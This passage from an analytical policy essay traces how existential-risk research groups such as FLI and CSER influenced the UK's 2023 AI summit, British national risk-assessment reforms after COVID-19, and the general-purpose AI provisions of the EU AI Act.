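ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, is the obvious alternative explanation. Because GPT-4 and FLI's letter came eight days apart, it would be hard to separate their effects even with a perfect daily count of newspaper articles or speeches in Parliament. A comparison with other governments is more helpful. Lawfare credits ChatGPT with driving the G7's work on AI in 2023 under Japan's presidency, which led to a set of principles and a detailed code of conduct for developers. None of the three centres is based in Japan. The G7's work suggests that rich countries would have held high-level talks about AI that year without FLI. But the code also covers evaluations for "self-replicating" models, a danger that ordinary use of ChatGPT does not bring to mind, so concern about extreme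 risks had reached those negotiations too, by some route.

Company leaders had unusually good access to Sunak. The UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), a joint statement with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, lists the risks they discussed, "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". The meeting took place on 24 May, six days before the extinction statement, so that statement can't have introduced the prime minister to the idea. FLI's letter, which had been public for about two months, might have done so.

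This access is hard to separate from the centres' influence, because the companies had absorbed some of the same ideas. Tallinn, of CSER and FLI, was an early investor in DeepMind, and Dafoe had left GovAI to work there. An executive who talked to Sunak about extinction in May 2023 may well have been passing on arguments from Oxford or Cambridge. He may also have preferred discussing future systems to discussing regulation of current products. At events held alongside the summit, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience heard some people make a similar complaint, that technology companies were behind the government's narrow focus on frontier AI.

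The warnings from scientists are also hard to separate from the campaigns. Hinton left Google in May 2023 and began warning publicly about the dangers, apparently without prompting from any centre. Bengio's involvement came more directly through the campaigners. He signed FLI's letter in March and the extinction statement in May, joined the taskforce's advisory board in September, and took on the science report in November. Ministers would presumably have listened to a Turing Award winner anyway, but FLI gave him an early and very public occasion to speak.

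The UK government's announcement, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, mentioned the previous week's warning from "dozens of leading experts" and Sunak's meeting with the three companies, but not FLI or a pause. It is the closest thing to an official explanation of the decision, and it suggests that the one-sentence warning, which proposed no policy, had more influence than FLI's letter calling for a pause.

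Sunak also wanted Britain to look important in technology, and a summit suited that aim. The same announcement ranked Britain third in the world for AI, argued that leaving the EU let it act faster, and welcomed a new European headquarters for the software company Palantir. The summit was less obviously useful for winning an election. Even Gill's favourable assessment, *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, said voters were unlikely to notice the success. Arguing with other governments over the words "catastrophic harm" also seems more trouble than publicity alone would justify, which is some reason to think he took the danger seriously.

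ChatGPT alone would very likely have led to ministerial meetings about AI in 2023, and probably to a summit somewhere before long. The British summit's focus on catastrophic risk is harder to explain without the people who had spent years developing the subject. *After the Summit* (2023) describes shared international knowledge of long-term AI risk as valuable and "not apparently imminent in any other forum". Haydn Belfield, a researcher at CSER, was more modest that autumn about the role of groups like his. They had been petitioning the government for years, and he wasn't sure they had become any better at it, but he thought the world had got worse.

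GovAI's director, Ben Garfinkel, wrote that policymakers had awakened "quite abruptly" to how much AI might change, and that concrete policy proposals were "in short supply". GovAI had by then worked on the subject for years. In Kingdon's terms, a policy window had opened in 2023 while the specialists were still working out what to propose. A new team of researchers could start testing models straight away, whereas a verifiable global pause would have needed inspectors, definitions and China's agreement, none of which FLI's letter supplied.

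### After Bletchley

Britain and South Korea held a follow-up meeting in Seoul in May 2024. The UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024* still put safety first and promised to build on commitments from developers. France called the third summit, held in Paris in February 2025, an "Action" summit. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* found that it had exposed "deep fractures" between governments and that the series might no longer play the role its founders intended. In a hostile blog post, *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, thezvi complained that a leaked draft of the closing statement dealt with market concentration and jobs but ignored catastrophic risks. India called the next one, in February 2026, an "Impact" summit. Over the four summits, "safety" disappeared from the title and attention moved towards investment and economic benefits.

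British politics moved the same way. Labour won the July 2024 election, and its AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 treated AI as critical to economic growth (Shearer and Davies, 2025, *Code Dependency*). Shearer and Davies criticise the plan, mainly because they think it will strengthen technology monopolies. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* describes a similar reversal in the United States. Existential concerns "took center stage" in 2023, but any agreement on guardrails soon disappeared. Altman told Congress that regulation was "essential", and fifteen months later OpenAI was lobbying against what the institute calls a minor safety provision.

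The institute that Sunak founded continued under Labour, which renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and told it to concentrate on serious dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. It still tests the strongest models. Some people saw the new name as a retreat from safety. For the centres the change was a mixed result, since engineered pathogens are among their oldest concerns and social bias was never one of them.

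FLI responded to the loss of official interest by asking for a ban with no end date instead of a six-month pause. In October 2025 it released a *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. The prohibition would last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that this can be done safely, as well as "strong public buy-in". FLI's site, which dates the statement 22 September, lists 134,015 signatures, about four times as many as the pause letter. No country has adopted the ban.

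More signatures may mean that more people are worried, or that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) has become better at reaching them. FLI's newsletter had just over 25,000 subscribers when the pause letter came out and now has more than 70,000, according to its site. In February 2024, FLI and The Elders, a group of former heads of state and other public figures, published a letter asking world leaders to act on climate change, pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI. It has 2,672 signatures, far fewer than the pause letter. FLI may have promoted it less or aimed it at fewer people, but such a large gap suggests that the interest of 2023 was in AI and did little to increase interest in existential risk in general.

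### Slowing down in 2026

The idea of slowing AI development returned to Parliament in 2026, largely through a newer campaign group, ControlAI. It reported in The Spectator Australia that over a hundred British parliamentarians had backed its statement on the extinction risk from AI, and that the House of Lords had held two debates on superintelligent AI in January, one of them on an international moratorium. ControlAI gave no comparable figure for 2022, and it has an interest in making support look strong. Still, the moratorium debate put a stronger version of FLI's 2023 request on the Lords' formal agenda. ControlAI itself said that Downing Street had "not yet caught up".

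A new AI model again seems to have prompted much of the attention to AI risk. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, the head of a think tank that lobbies on AI risk wrote that Anthropic's model Fable 5 had "cracked open a brief window of attention" in 2026, but that policymakers were still worried about the wrong risks. The author has an obvious stake in calling for more advocacy. But much the same happened in 2023, when a model's release made officials curious and campaigners had a short time to tell them which risks to worry about.

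## What the UK changed in its risk planning after 2020

The centres' influence is easier to trace in Britain's general disaster planning than in its sudden interest in AI. In 2020 and 2021, a small group from the centres gave Parliament and the government a detailed list of requests, with costs. A House of Lords committee took up several of these requests, and ministers replied to the committee in writing. By the end of 2025, enough time had passed to see which replies had led to action.

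The Cabinet Office lists dangers to the country in the National Security Risk Assessment, which is classified and used by planners, and publishes a higher-level version, the National Risk Register. For each danger, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", a severe version of the event that they still consider plausible. They then estimate how likely it is and how much harm it would do, and plot the two on a grid. In 2020, officials estimated likelihood over the following two years.

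COVID-19 exposed serious flaws in the UK's risk planning. Governments had ranked a pandemic among the gravest threats for a decade, but they were thinking of influenza. According to the House of Lords committee report *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), the 2017 register projected up to 100 deaths from other new infectious diseases. The committee's chair, Lord Arbuthnot, recalled that figure in a debate transcribed by Parallel Parliament (2023) and put the British death toll from COVID-19 at 211,000.

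### What the centres asked for

Sam Hilton and Caroline Baylon, who ran the APPG for Future Generations and were also research affiliates at CSER, had criticised the assessment in a 2020 paper. Ord attached extracts from the paper to *Three lines of defence*, his written evidence to the Lords committee in January 2021. Hilton and Baylon thought the assessment left out improbable and emerging risks and gave too much weight to recent events. They also objected to describing risks by what officials considered reasonable to plan for. A disaster too large to plan for can then be left out, however likely it is. They wanted more outside experts involved, and they noted that nobody had the job of checking whether departments' plans were any good.

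Ord's own proposal dealt mainly with that last problem. He borrowed a structure from industry that separates the people who manage a risk, those who oversee them and those who audit the whole arrangement. Eight small units inside departments would manage particular dangers, such as AI, biological threats and failure of the electricity grid. A Deputy National Security Adviser for extreme risks, with an office of 11 including the adviser, would hold the departments to account. A legally independent National Extreme Risks Institute, with a staff of 13, would audit them all.

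Ord estimated that this would cost £8.26 million a year. About half would go on salaries and offices and half on first projects, including a six-person "red team" to look for weaknesses by running scenarios such as a major cyber-attack. He added that philanthropists might contribute about £5 million and that about 20 people had expressed interest in working in the new bodies. A minister could reasonably have questioned how independent the institute would be of the people proposing it.

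*Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021) made much the same case to the government that June, but it proposed a Chief Risk Officer instead of a Deputy National Security Adviser, and the cost was now £8.3 million. It recommended that the government define "reasonable worst-case scenario" more clearly and assess the country's vulnerability to each danger as well as its likelihood. It also proposed a permanent red team, at £800,000 a year, and changes to the rules on public spending.

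Those rules come from the Green Book, the Treasury's guide to judging whether a project is worth its cost. Officials discount future benefits at a standard rate of 3.5% a year, so preventing £100 of damage in thirty years' time is worth about £36 today. *Future Proof* recommended removing "pure time preference", the half a percentage point of the rate that reflects impatience. That would raise the £36 to about £41. A larger problem is that the rate is also based on the assumption that people will be richer in future and so need each pound less, whereas a sufficiently bad catastrophe would leave them poorer. Ord and colleagues wanted the Treasury to acknowledge that its formula did not work for such cases, and to make the rate fall faster over long periods.

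CSER's institutional evidence to the Lords was quite different. In *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, Avin, Sundaram and colleagues asked the committee to consider how dangers interact with weaknesses in society, such as fragile food supplies or political polarisation. They also wanted more regular scanning for new threats and lifelong accountability for high-technology military systems. They did not raise the two-year horizon or worst-case scenarios. Their advice may well be sound, but it would be much harder to tell whether a government had followed it.

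The more specific requests came from an overlapping set of people. Hilton co-wrote the paper that Ord attached, contributed the risk-management chapter of *Future Proof* and gave evidence to the Lords. A request that appears in several of these documents is better counted as one campaign than as several independent expert opinions.

### The Lords committee

The committee on risk assessment and risk planning began work in October 2020. Hilton gives the APPG part of the credit for its creation. The committee heard 85 witnesses and received 99 written submissions, so the centres supplied a small part of its evidence, but two of its members had ties to CSER, Martin Rees as a co-founder and Des Browne as a visiting researcher. Piers Millett and Cassidy Nelson of FHI gave oral evidence. Four of the seven people who wrote endorsements for the opening pages of *Future Proof* took part in the committee's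 work, Rees and Browne as members and Toby Harris and Oliver Letwin as witnesses.

Baroness Neville-Rolfe, the minister who answered the debate on the committee's report in January 2023, thought Rees had been especially important. Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023) records her describing the report as "fathered—or perhaps grandfathered" by him. Compliments are routine in the Lords, but she credited one ordinary member with originating the report when she could have praised only the chair.

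The committee published its findings in December 2021, and several of them resemble the centres' requests. It recommended assessing risks over five years, and the rarest, slowest and most serious over fifteen years as well. It wanted officials to describe more than one scenario where a danger could take several forms, and to rate the country's vulnerability. It also recommended a Government Chief Risk Officer to head a new Office for Preparedness and Resilience, which would set standards, audit departments and have a standing council of outside experts. The committee asked for a spending target for resilience and complained that the Green Book's discount rates favoured short-term gains.

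The Chief Risk Officer is the closest match, although the committee's version was simpler than Ord's. The committee wanted one office to both oversee and audit departments, whereas Ord had proposed an independent institute for the audits. The committee's office would also handle general preparedness, including for floods and power cuts, while Ord's new bodies were to concentrate on extreme risks.

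On longer time horizons, the report relied mostly on people outside the centres. It quotes Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, who told the committee that with a two-year outlook "you get the wrong answer", as well as Harris, who chaired the National Preparedness Commission, and Carina Fearnley. Roger Hargreaves, the official in charge of the assessment, defended the two-year outlook on the grounds that longer forecasts are less certain. The committee therefore had to choose between two senior government figures, and Hilton and Baylon's criticism supported the position Vallance already held.

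Hardly anyone disagreed that the process needed outside challenge. Hargreaves told the committee that finding a way to bring in independent challenge was "probably our highest priority for the next round". A former national security adviser, the director of a think tank and a university lecturer made similar points, and the statistician David Spiegelhalter called for a red team.

The committee also had access that no campaigner could get. Its members read part of the classified assessment in June 2021 and spoke privately with two successive ministers about how to amend it. Researchers would have no evidence to cite for any influence Rees or Browne had there.

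### The government's answer

The Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (March 2022) accepted many recommendations, promised to consider others and refused two. It often "agrees with the principle" of a recommendation, but this wording usually commits ministers to less than the committee had asked for.

Ministers made their firmest promises about the risk assessment. Officials would use several scenarios where this reduced uncertainty and where the scenarios would need different responses. They would assess risks over periods of up to five years "where appropriate", but thought the uncertainty became unacceptable after two years for malicious risks, meaning deliberate attacks. Slow-moving, or "chronic", risks would get their own method. Ministers made no promise about the fifteen-year assessment.

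The government was much more cautious about accountability. The Cabinet Office committed only to "further consideration" of a Chief Risk Officer after an internal review of crisis capabilities and the public inquiry into COVID-19. It warned that a new post could weaken the accountability of those already responsible for managing risks. This objection is fair, because a health secretary may worry less about the next pandemic if one central official is responsible for every risk. *Future Proof* had tried to address this by leaving responsibility for each risk with a department and its minister, and having the Chief Risk Officer check that they acted. It suggested that the National Audit Office could do the auditing if ministers did not want a new institute.

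The price can hardly have been the obstacle. *Future Proof* put the cost of COVID-19 at more than £300 billion in 2020 alone, enough to pay for Ord's scheme for about 36,000 years. It seems more likely that ministers or departments disliked creating an official with the power to tell them their plans were inadequate. Britain had not agreed to appoint a chief risk officer five weeks before the reply, when the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk published its joint paper with Ord and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. By then, they were proposing annual meetings of chief risk officers from around the world.

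The government said it would explore investment further in its coming resilience strategy, but it set no spending target and did not promise to change the discount rate.

### What had happened by the end of 2025

The government published the promised strategy in December 2022 as the UK Government Resilience Framework. It published a fuller National Risk Register in August 2023, and a new government published a Resilience Action Plan in July 2025. *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective*, which Hilton published in December 2025 under the name weeatquince (2025), traces what happened to the requests. The table combines his findings with the government's promises.

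| Asked | Promised | Done by December 2025 | Not done, or not visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look further ahead | Up to five years where possible; two for deliberate attacks | Five years for some risks | The Lords committee's fifteen-year assessment of the rarest risks |
| Rely less on one worst-case scenario | Several scenarios where they would help | The public register describes variations on its scenarios | The worst-case scenario is still the basis of each entry |
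| Make somebody clearly accountable | "Further consideration" of a Chief Risk Officer | A resilience director and a Head of Resilience in the Cabinet Office | Statutory powers; oversight of risk management |
| Bring in outside challenge | An assessment open to outside experts (2023); outside scrutiny and red-teaming (2025) | A one-off review by the Royal Academy of Engineering | A standing independent body; evidence that officials kept the 2023 promise |
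| Change spending rules and fund resilience | Further work on investment | Nothing public | A spending target; a lower discount rate |
| Cover very unlikely disasters | Separate treatment of chronic risks | Official documents on chronic risks and national security discuss AI | Supervolcanoes in the public register |

Hilton called the changes "incremental, although not transformative". He found that the government had become noticeably better at identifying risks, but that accountability had barely improved. The Cabinet Office's new resilience posts have no statutory powers. In 2023 the government revised the Orange Book, its guide to risk management, to help departments check their own arrangements. Hilton found that local resilience forums, the groups of emergency services and councils that plan for disasters in each area, had improved a little, but he could find no public change to the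 spending rules. Since he was reviewing his own campaign, his negative findings are more convincing than his positive ones. He also pointed out that officials do much of this work in private, so there may be improvements that outsiders cannot see.

His account of time horizons mostly matches the published register. It assesses accidents and natural hazards over five years and malicious risks over two, as the government had said it would. He perhaps gave the government slightly too much credit on scenarios. Since 2023 the entries have described how an event might vary, but each still starts from a reasonable worst case. In July 2024 the public inquiry into COVID-19 was still telling the government to stop relying on single scenarios of this kind.

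Assessing risks over five years instead of two has a limited effect on how officials treat extreme ones. If a hazard is equally likely every year, the longer period makes its recorded chance about two and a half times as high. In his evidence, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from a supervolcano at roughly 1 in 10,000 per century, which is 1 in 500,000 over two years and 1 in 200,000 over five. An official who sorts risks by likelihood would treat those two numbers the same. Even fifteen years would give only about 1 in 67,000. To get such a risk onto the list, officials would have to give much more weight to its severity.

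The exception for malicious risks matters even more. In the same evidence, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 10,000 for natural ones. A terrorist or hostile state releasing an engineered virus would be a malicious risk, so the longer horizon applies to the kind of pandemic that worried him less. The government had a reason for the exception, since nobody can say much about terrorists' intentions five years from now. But the technology for making viruses changes over longer periods than two years, and officials could try to forecast those changes without forecasting anyone's intentions.

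### How much COVID-19 explains

Nearly everything in the table happened after the worst pandemic in a century, and governments tend to reform their risk planning after disasters regardless of who has been lobbying them. Ord's evidence includes an example that did not require an existential-risk centre. Britain added volcanic ash to its national assessment in 2012, only after Icelandic eruptions in 2010 and 2011 had disrupted flights, although records from the 1700s suggested that something similar would happen again.

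The Cabinet Office said it had already identified many of the committee's improvements through internal exercises and other reports, including the National Audit Office's report on preparedness for COVID-19. The details support this claim in several cases, though it deserves some suspicion because departments like to say they had already thought of a good idea. The government's plan for future pandemics came from a review by Nigel Boardman. Plans to make risk management a recognised profession within the civil service came from Boardman's review, another by Francis Maude and pressure from MPs on the Public Accounts Committee. The national Situation Centre that Mordaunt had mentioned in her speech was operating by September 2021, before the Lords reported.

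The timing also limits how much credit *Future Proof* can be given. In March 2021 the government's review of foreign and security policy had promised a resilience strategy and a fresh look at risk assessment. When the Future of Humanity Institute announced *Future Proof* in June, it quoted Mercer, the head of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, saying that the government had "already committed to" the strategy and a biosecurity review. *Future Proof* could have influenced their content, but it did not start them.

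Hilton and Baylon have a better claim, because their paper came earlier. Brian and Hilton (2021), in *APPG for Future Generations Impact Report 2020 − 2021*, report that Cabinet Office staff said privately in a November 2020 email that they would review the assessment's methods. The government promised this publicly four months later, and a Deputy National Security Adviser wrote to thank Hilton for his contribution. This is good evidence that officials read the paper and found it useful, but weaker evidence that it caused the review, since the assessment had failed publicly months earlier and officials might have reviewed it anyway. Brian and Hilton acknowledged that they might have succeeded easily because their suggestions were in line with what the government already planned.

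COVID-19 explains the five-year horizon less fully. The old assessment looked only two years ahead and still ranked a pandemic near the top of its list. Officials misjudged the kind of disease and the number of deaths, and looking three years further ahead would not have corrected either mistake. Somebody had to argue for the longer period on other grounds. Hilton and Baylon did, as did Vallance and the Lords committee, and the Royal Academy of Engineering was reviewing the method at the time. The centres' people seem to deserve some of the credit for the change, but not most of it.

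Both the centres' advice and the pandemic gave the government reason to improve its biological security. Millett, of FHI, told the Lords that carrying out the existing 2018 strategy "would go a long way" towards closing the gaps. The committee quoted him and recommended a refreshed strategy with an implementation plan. Ministers accepted, promised the document for 2022 and published it in June 2023. Every step from Millett's evidence to the official strategy is on the record. But ministers had already listed the refresh among their priorities in March 2021, and any British government would almost certainly have revisited its plans for biological threats after COVID-19.

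The treatment of AI is harder to attribute to the pandemic. The National AI Strategy, published in September 2021, said that the government "takes the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously, meaning the risk from a machine with abilities as broad as a person's and goals its makers did not intend. This was more than a year before ChatGPT was released, and the coronavirus gave officials no reason to write that sentence. It closely follows what FHI and CSER had been saying for years. *Reconfiguring Resilience for Existential Risk* (Maas, Cooke and colleagues, 2021), CSER's reply to the consultation on the resilience strategy, welcomed the commitment within days. It also asked ministers to include existential risks in the resilience strategy's opening vision and to explain how that strategy would work after 2030. By 2025 official analysis of chronic risks included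 AI, but by then two years of public alarm about chatbots were another possible explanation.

The centres' most distinctive requests had the least success. By the end of 2025 Britain had no National Extreme Risks Institute and no Chief Risk Officer with authority over departments. The Treasury had not publicly changed how it discounts the distant future, and the public register left out the rare disasters that Hilton and Baylon had worried about. Most of the reforms that did happen also had support from officials, auditors or the chief scientific adviser. If the centres had been the main force behind those reforms, more of their distinctive requests would probably have succeeded.

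Their work was still not pointless, because COVID-19 opened a policy window in Kingdon's sense, and Hilton and Baylon had a proposal ready in late 2020. *Future Proof* argued that the government had to act before the public's willingness to prepare faded, as immunity does after an infection. Progress on outside challenge has been slow despite agreement on almost every side. Hargreaves called for it in 2020, and Ord estimated the cost of a red team in January 2021. The COVID-19 inquiry recommended red teams in July 2024, and ministers promised a year later to use them. When Hilton wrote his review in December 2025, he was still waiting to see whether they would.

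## Laws the centres worked for

Ministers could drop most of Britain's risk-planning reforms without asking Parliament, but a law is harder to undo. It is also easier to study, because anyone can compare the clauses a centre proposed with those that legislators passed. FLI has done most of the centres' legislative work, and its biggest claim is about the European Union's AI Act.

### General-purpose AI in the EU AI Act

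EU laws start with a draft from the European Commission. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, each amend it, and then all three negotiate a final text in closed meetings called trilogues. The Commission published its draft of the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The draft sorted AI systems into three levels of risk: unacceptable, high, and low or minimal. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) explains that whether a system counted as high-risk depended on its intended purpose. For example, software for screening job applicants would be high-risk, but a spam filter would not.

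The draft mostly did not cover large language models, because they have no single intended purpose. The Commission thought a definition of general-purpose AI was unnecessary "as only high-risk use is regulated", according to minutes published in *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), an investigation for the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory. If a small firm built a recruitment tool on OpenAI's model, the firm would have to show that the tool met the rules, and OpenAI would have no duties.

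FLI opened a Brussels office in mid-2021 with a team of three, including Mark Brakel, a former diplomat. It argued from the start that the law should cover general-purpose systems. CSER also took part in the consultation that August, through *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation* (Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2021), which welcomed the draft. In November, Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, added an article that would have exempted general-purpose AI from the law.

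At a European Parliament hearing in March 2022, Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), asked for the draft's requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) to apply to these systems. Jones (2022), in *FLI March 2022 Newsletter*, called this FLI's debut at the Parliament. FLI's *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022), from the same month, covered nine other subjects, including whistleblowers, conflicts of interest and the public's right to complain.

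Two months later, the Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) proposed clauses requiring developers to comply fully with Article 15 and follow the other high-risk requirements "to the fullest extent possible". Developers would also have to assess foreseeable misuse, keep checking for new risks, give customers safety information and register their systems in an EU database. An outside body would assess each system before it went on sale.

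In the paper, which does not mention extinction, FLI argued that one flaw in a widely used model could spread to hundreds of products, and that the developer, usually a large American or Chinese company, was in the best position to find it. FLI drew on ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, for several arguments about the burden on small European firms. *General Purpose AI* (Muller 2023) updated ALLAI's analysis the following spring, as the Parliament was settling its position.

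France held the Council presidency in the first half of 2022. In May it proposed that developers of general-purpose AI meet standards of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain a risk management system. *FLI May 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022) reported this under the headline "France backs major FLI position". The French text was close to Tegmark's request, and FLI had run a workshop on the subject just before. But the workshop was for assistants in the Parliament, and the proposal came from a government in the Council, so the timing is weak evidence that the workshop led to the proposal.

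According to Schyns, Google told the Commission that the French proposal "completely shifts the burden" to developers, and Microsoft saw no need for a section on general-purpose AI. The US government sent the Council a paper in September 2022 saying that risk-management duties for all developers of general-purpose AI would be burdensome and sometimes impossible. That December the Council agreed to put some requirements on general-purpose systems, but left the Commission to decide which requirements in a later act, at least a year and a half away.

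OpenAI released ChatGPT about a week before that agreement, while the Parliament was still working on its own position. By March 2023 its two lead negotiators wanted the high-risk category to include systems that wrote complex text without human oversight. Axel Voss, a German conservative who had included a version of FLI's proposal in an early opinion, said this change would cover many activities "that are not risky at all". In June the Parliament settled on separate duties for "foundation models", which developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks.

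Brakel and Uuk (2023) responded in July in *FLI Position Paper*, asking negotiators to treat all general-purpose AI as one class because companies might otherwise restructure to fall into the class with lighter rules. They also wanted outside assessment, a new EU agency, and "know-your-customer" checks, in which a developer finds out how its business customers are using a model and restricts access if it sees a danger.

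By autumn the negotiators were discussing stricter rules for only the most capable models. On 10 November the talks stalled when Germany, France and Italy refused to accept tighter regulation of foundation models (Verfassungsblog, 2023). France, whose backing FLI had announced eighteen months earlier, had nearly removed the rules. By then it had a promising AI company, Mistral, founded that May, whose adviser Cédric O, a former digital minister, was campaigning against the Parliament's text. FLI warned in *Protect the EU AI Act* that voluntary codes were "weak substitutes for mandatory regulation". The negotiators reached a compromise on 8 December after a 36-hour session, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024).

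### FLI's wording and the enacted text

The final Act requires nearly every developer of a general-purpose model to document the model, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Heavier duties apply only to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model whose training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The legal definition of systemic risk, quoted in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), covers serious effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread "at scale across the value chain", but it doesn't use the word "existential".

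| What FLI asked for | What the Act contains |
|---|---|
| General-purpose AI in the law itself, rather than a later act | A chapter on general-purpose models |
| One class for all general-purpose AI | Two classes, with the heavier duties only for models with systemic risk |
| Assessment of foreseeable misuse and new risks | Testing, and assessment and mitigation of systemic risks, for the heavier class |
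| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Cybersecurity, for the heavier class |
| Registration in an EU database | Notice to the Commission, for the heavier class |
| Assessment by an outside body before sale | No such requirement; the Commission can demand access and evaluate a model itself |
| Know-your-customer checks | No such requirement |
| A new EU agency | An AI Office inside the Commission |

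FLI got general-purpose AI into the law, but the law left out most of the outside checking FLI wanted. FLI also argued unsuccessfully for a single class, although a critic of the centres might say that a special class for the most powerful models suits the centres' concerns better than FLI's proposal did.

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model resembles one that Brakel and Uuk had proposed, but the shared wording is poor evidence of FLI's influence. The Act defines such a model partly by its ability to perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", regardless of how the developer puts it on the market. Brakel and Uuk's definition included "a wide range of distinct and downstream tasks" and a similar clause about the market. However, they presented it as a combination of the Council's and the Parliament's texts, and the Parliament had largely followed a Stanford University paper that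 used almost the same phrase.

The ban on manipulative AI more closely matches what FLI wanted. The Commission's draft banned AI that manipulated people by "subliminal" techniques, which Brakel thought left loopholes. The enacted ban, which has applied since February 2025, also covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Dragoș Tudorache, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators, had pushed for the wider version too. The change has more to do with protecting consumers than with human survival.

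Extreme risks appear more plainly in the Code of Practice of July 2025, a voluntary document that developers can follow to show they comply with the Act. It lists four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes considerable tension during the drafting over whether to concentrate on such dangers or give equal attention to fundamental rights. The article calls the result a compromise but finds that the four risks are largely traditional AI safety concerns. Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the expert groups that drafted the Code, and Markus Anderljung of GovAI was a vice-chair of another, which gave them a more direct role than lobbying would have.

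### How far FLI "helped shape" the Act

In its 2024 annual report, the Future of Life Institute called the Act a historic milestone "that we helped shape through years of dedicated policy work". Politico's 2022 article on FLI, as NEWS.am retells it, partly supports this claim, reporting that FLI had influenced some of the Act's most controversial elements and that Google and Microsoft had lost out. Kai Zenner, an adviser to Voss who worked on the Act, called FLI's staff "rather pragmatic" and praised their legal and technical expertise, though he thought they sometimes worried too much about technology. He had no obvious reason to flatter them. But the article came out a year before the final negotiations, in which the companies won back much of what they had lost.

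Many other organisations were trying to influence the same text. By mid-January 2023, members of the Parliament had recorded 1,012 meetings on AI with 551 lobbyists. Google had 28 and the consumer organisation BEUC had 18. FLI was not among the ten lobbyists with the most meetings, each of which had at least nine. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) found that 84 of the 97 meetings senior Commission officials held on AI in 2023 were with companies and trade associations, 12 were with civil society and one was with academics. These figures are only a rough measure of access, because most members of the Parliament did not have to report meetings. They are a worse measure of influence, because a small group can be persuasive in a few meetings.

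Many groups besides FLI wanted the law to cover general-purpose AI. The AI Now Institute and researchers from Mozilla and elsewhere published a brief on it with more than 50 signatories, most of them more interested in present harms than in extinction. An open letter hosted by Avaaz, a campaigning network, urged negotiators to resist voluntary codes. FLI and Corporate Europe Observatory both signed it, so the main account of the companies' lobbying comes from one of FLI's allies. The two groups still disagreed about extinction, and Corporate Europe Observatory's report *Byte by byte* says the focus on existential risk helped big technology firms by gaining them access to politicians and distracting from harm that AI was already causing.

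Gabriele Mazzini, the Commission official who led the drafting, is unsympathetic to FLI, but his account gives some support to the claim that it had influence. According to Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, Mazzini thinks ChatGPT created "enormous time pressure" and fuelled "apocalyptic scenarios", and that legislators therefore added rules on general-purpose AI to a nearly finished law. The article describes FLI's pause letter and a 2023 speech in which the Commission's president warned of extinction as part of this atmosphere. If that is right, FLI may have affected the final rules more by alarming the public than by drafting legal text.

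FLI can probably claim most credit for its part in the 2022 debate, when it argued for these rules before most voters had heard of large language models. Even without FLI, ChatGPT would very likely have led legislators to put some rules in the Act, but they would have had less material ready and might have concentrated on copyright and disinformation. It is fair to say that FLI "helped shape" the Act, mainly because that is a modest claim.

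### The Act in force

Duties for developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who signed CSER's 2021 submission, now chairs the Scientific Panel of experts that advises the AI Office.

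An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems until at least December 2027, The National Law Review reported that month. The amendment did not change the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models. The rules for general-purpose models, which FLI lobbied for and the Commission's 2021 draft lacked, have therefore come into operation before the rules for high-risk systems, which were the draft's main subject.

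It is much less clear whether the rules reduce risk. The European Commission says that most of the relevant developers have signed the Code of Practice and that its officials held technical meetings with them in the year before enforcement. But Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030. The strictest rules also seem not to cover ESM3, a biological model that could lower the barriers to making bioweapons, according to *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026). Brakel and Uuk had warned in 2023 that a law written around ChatGPT might miss systems able to create dangerous chemicals.

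The day before the Parliament's final vote, Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) and two other lobbying watchdogs complained that general-purpose AI had largely escaped the rules. That is about right for most such models, but the Act created binding duties where there had been none for the few most powerful ones, which matter most to the centres.

### The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act

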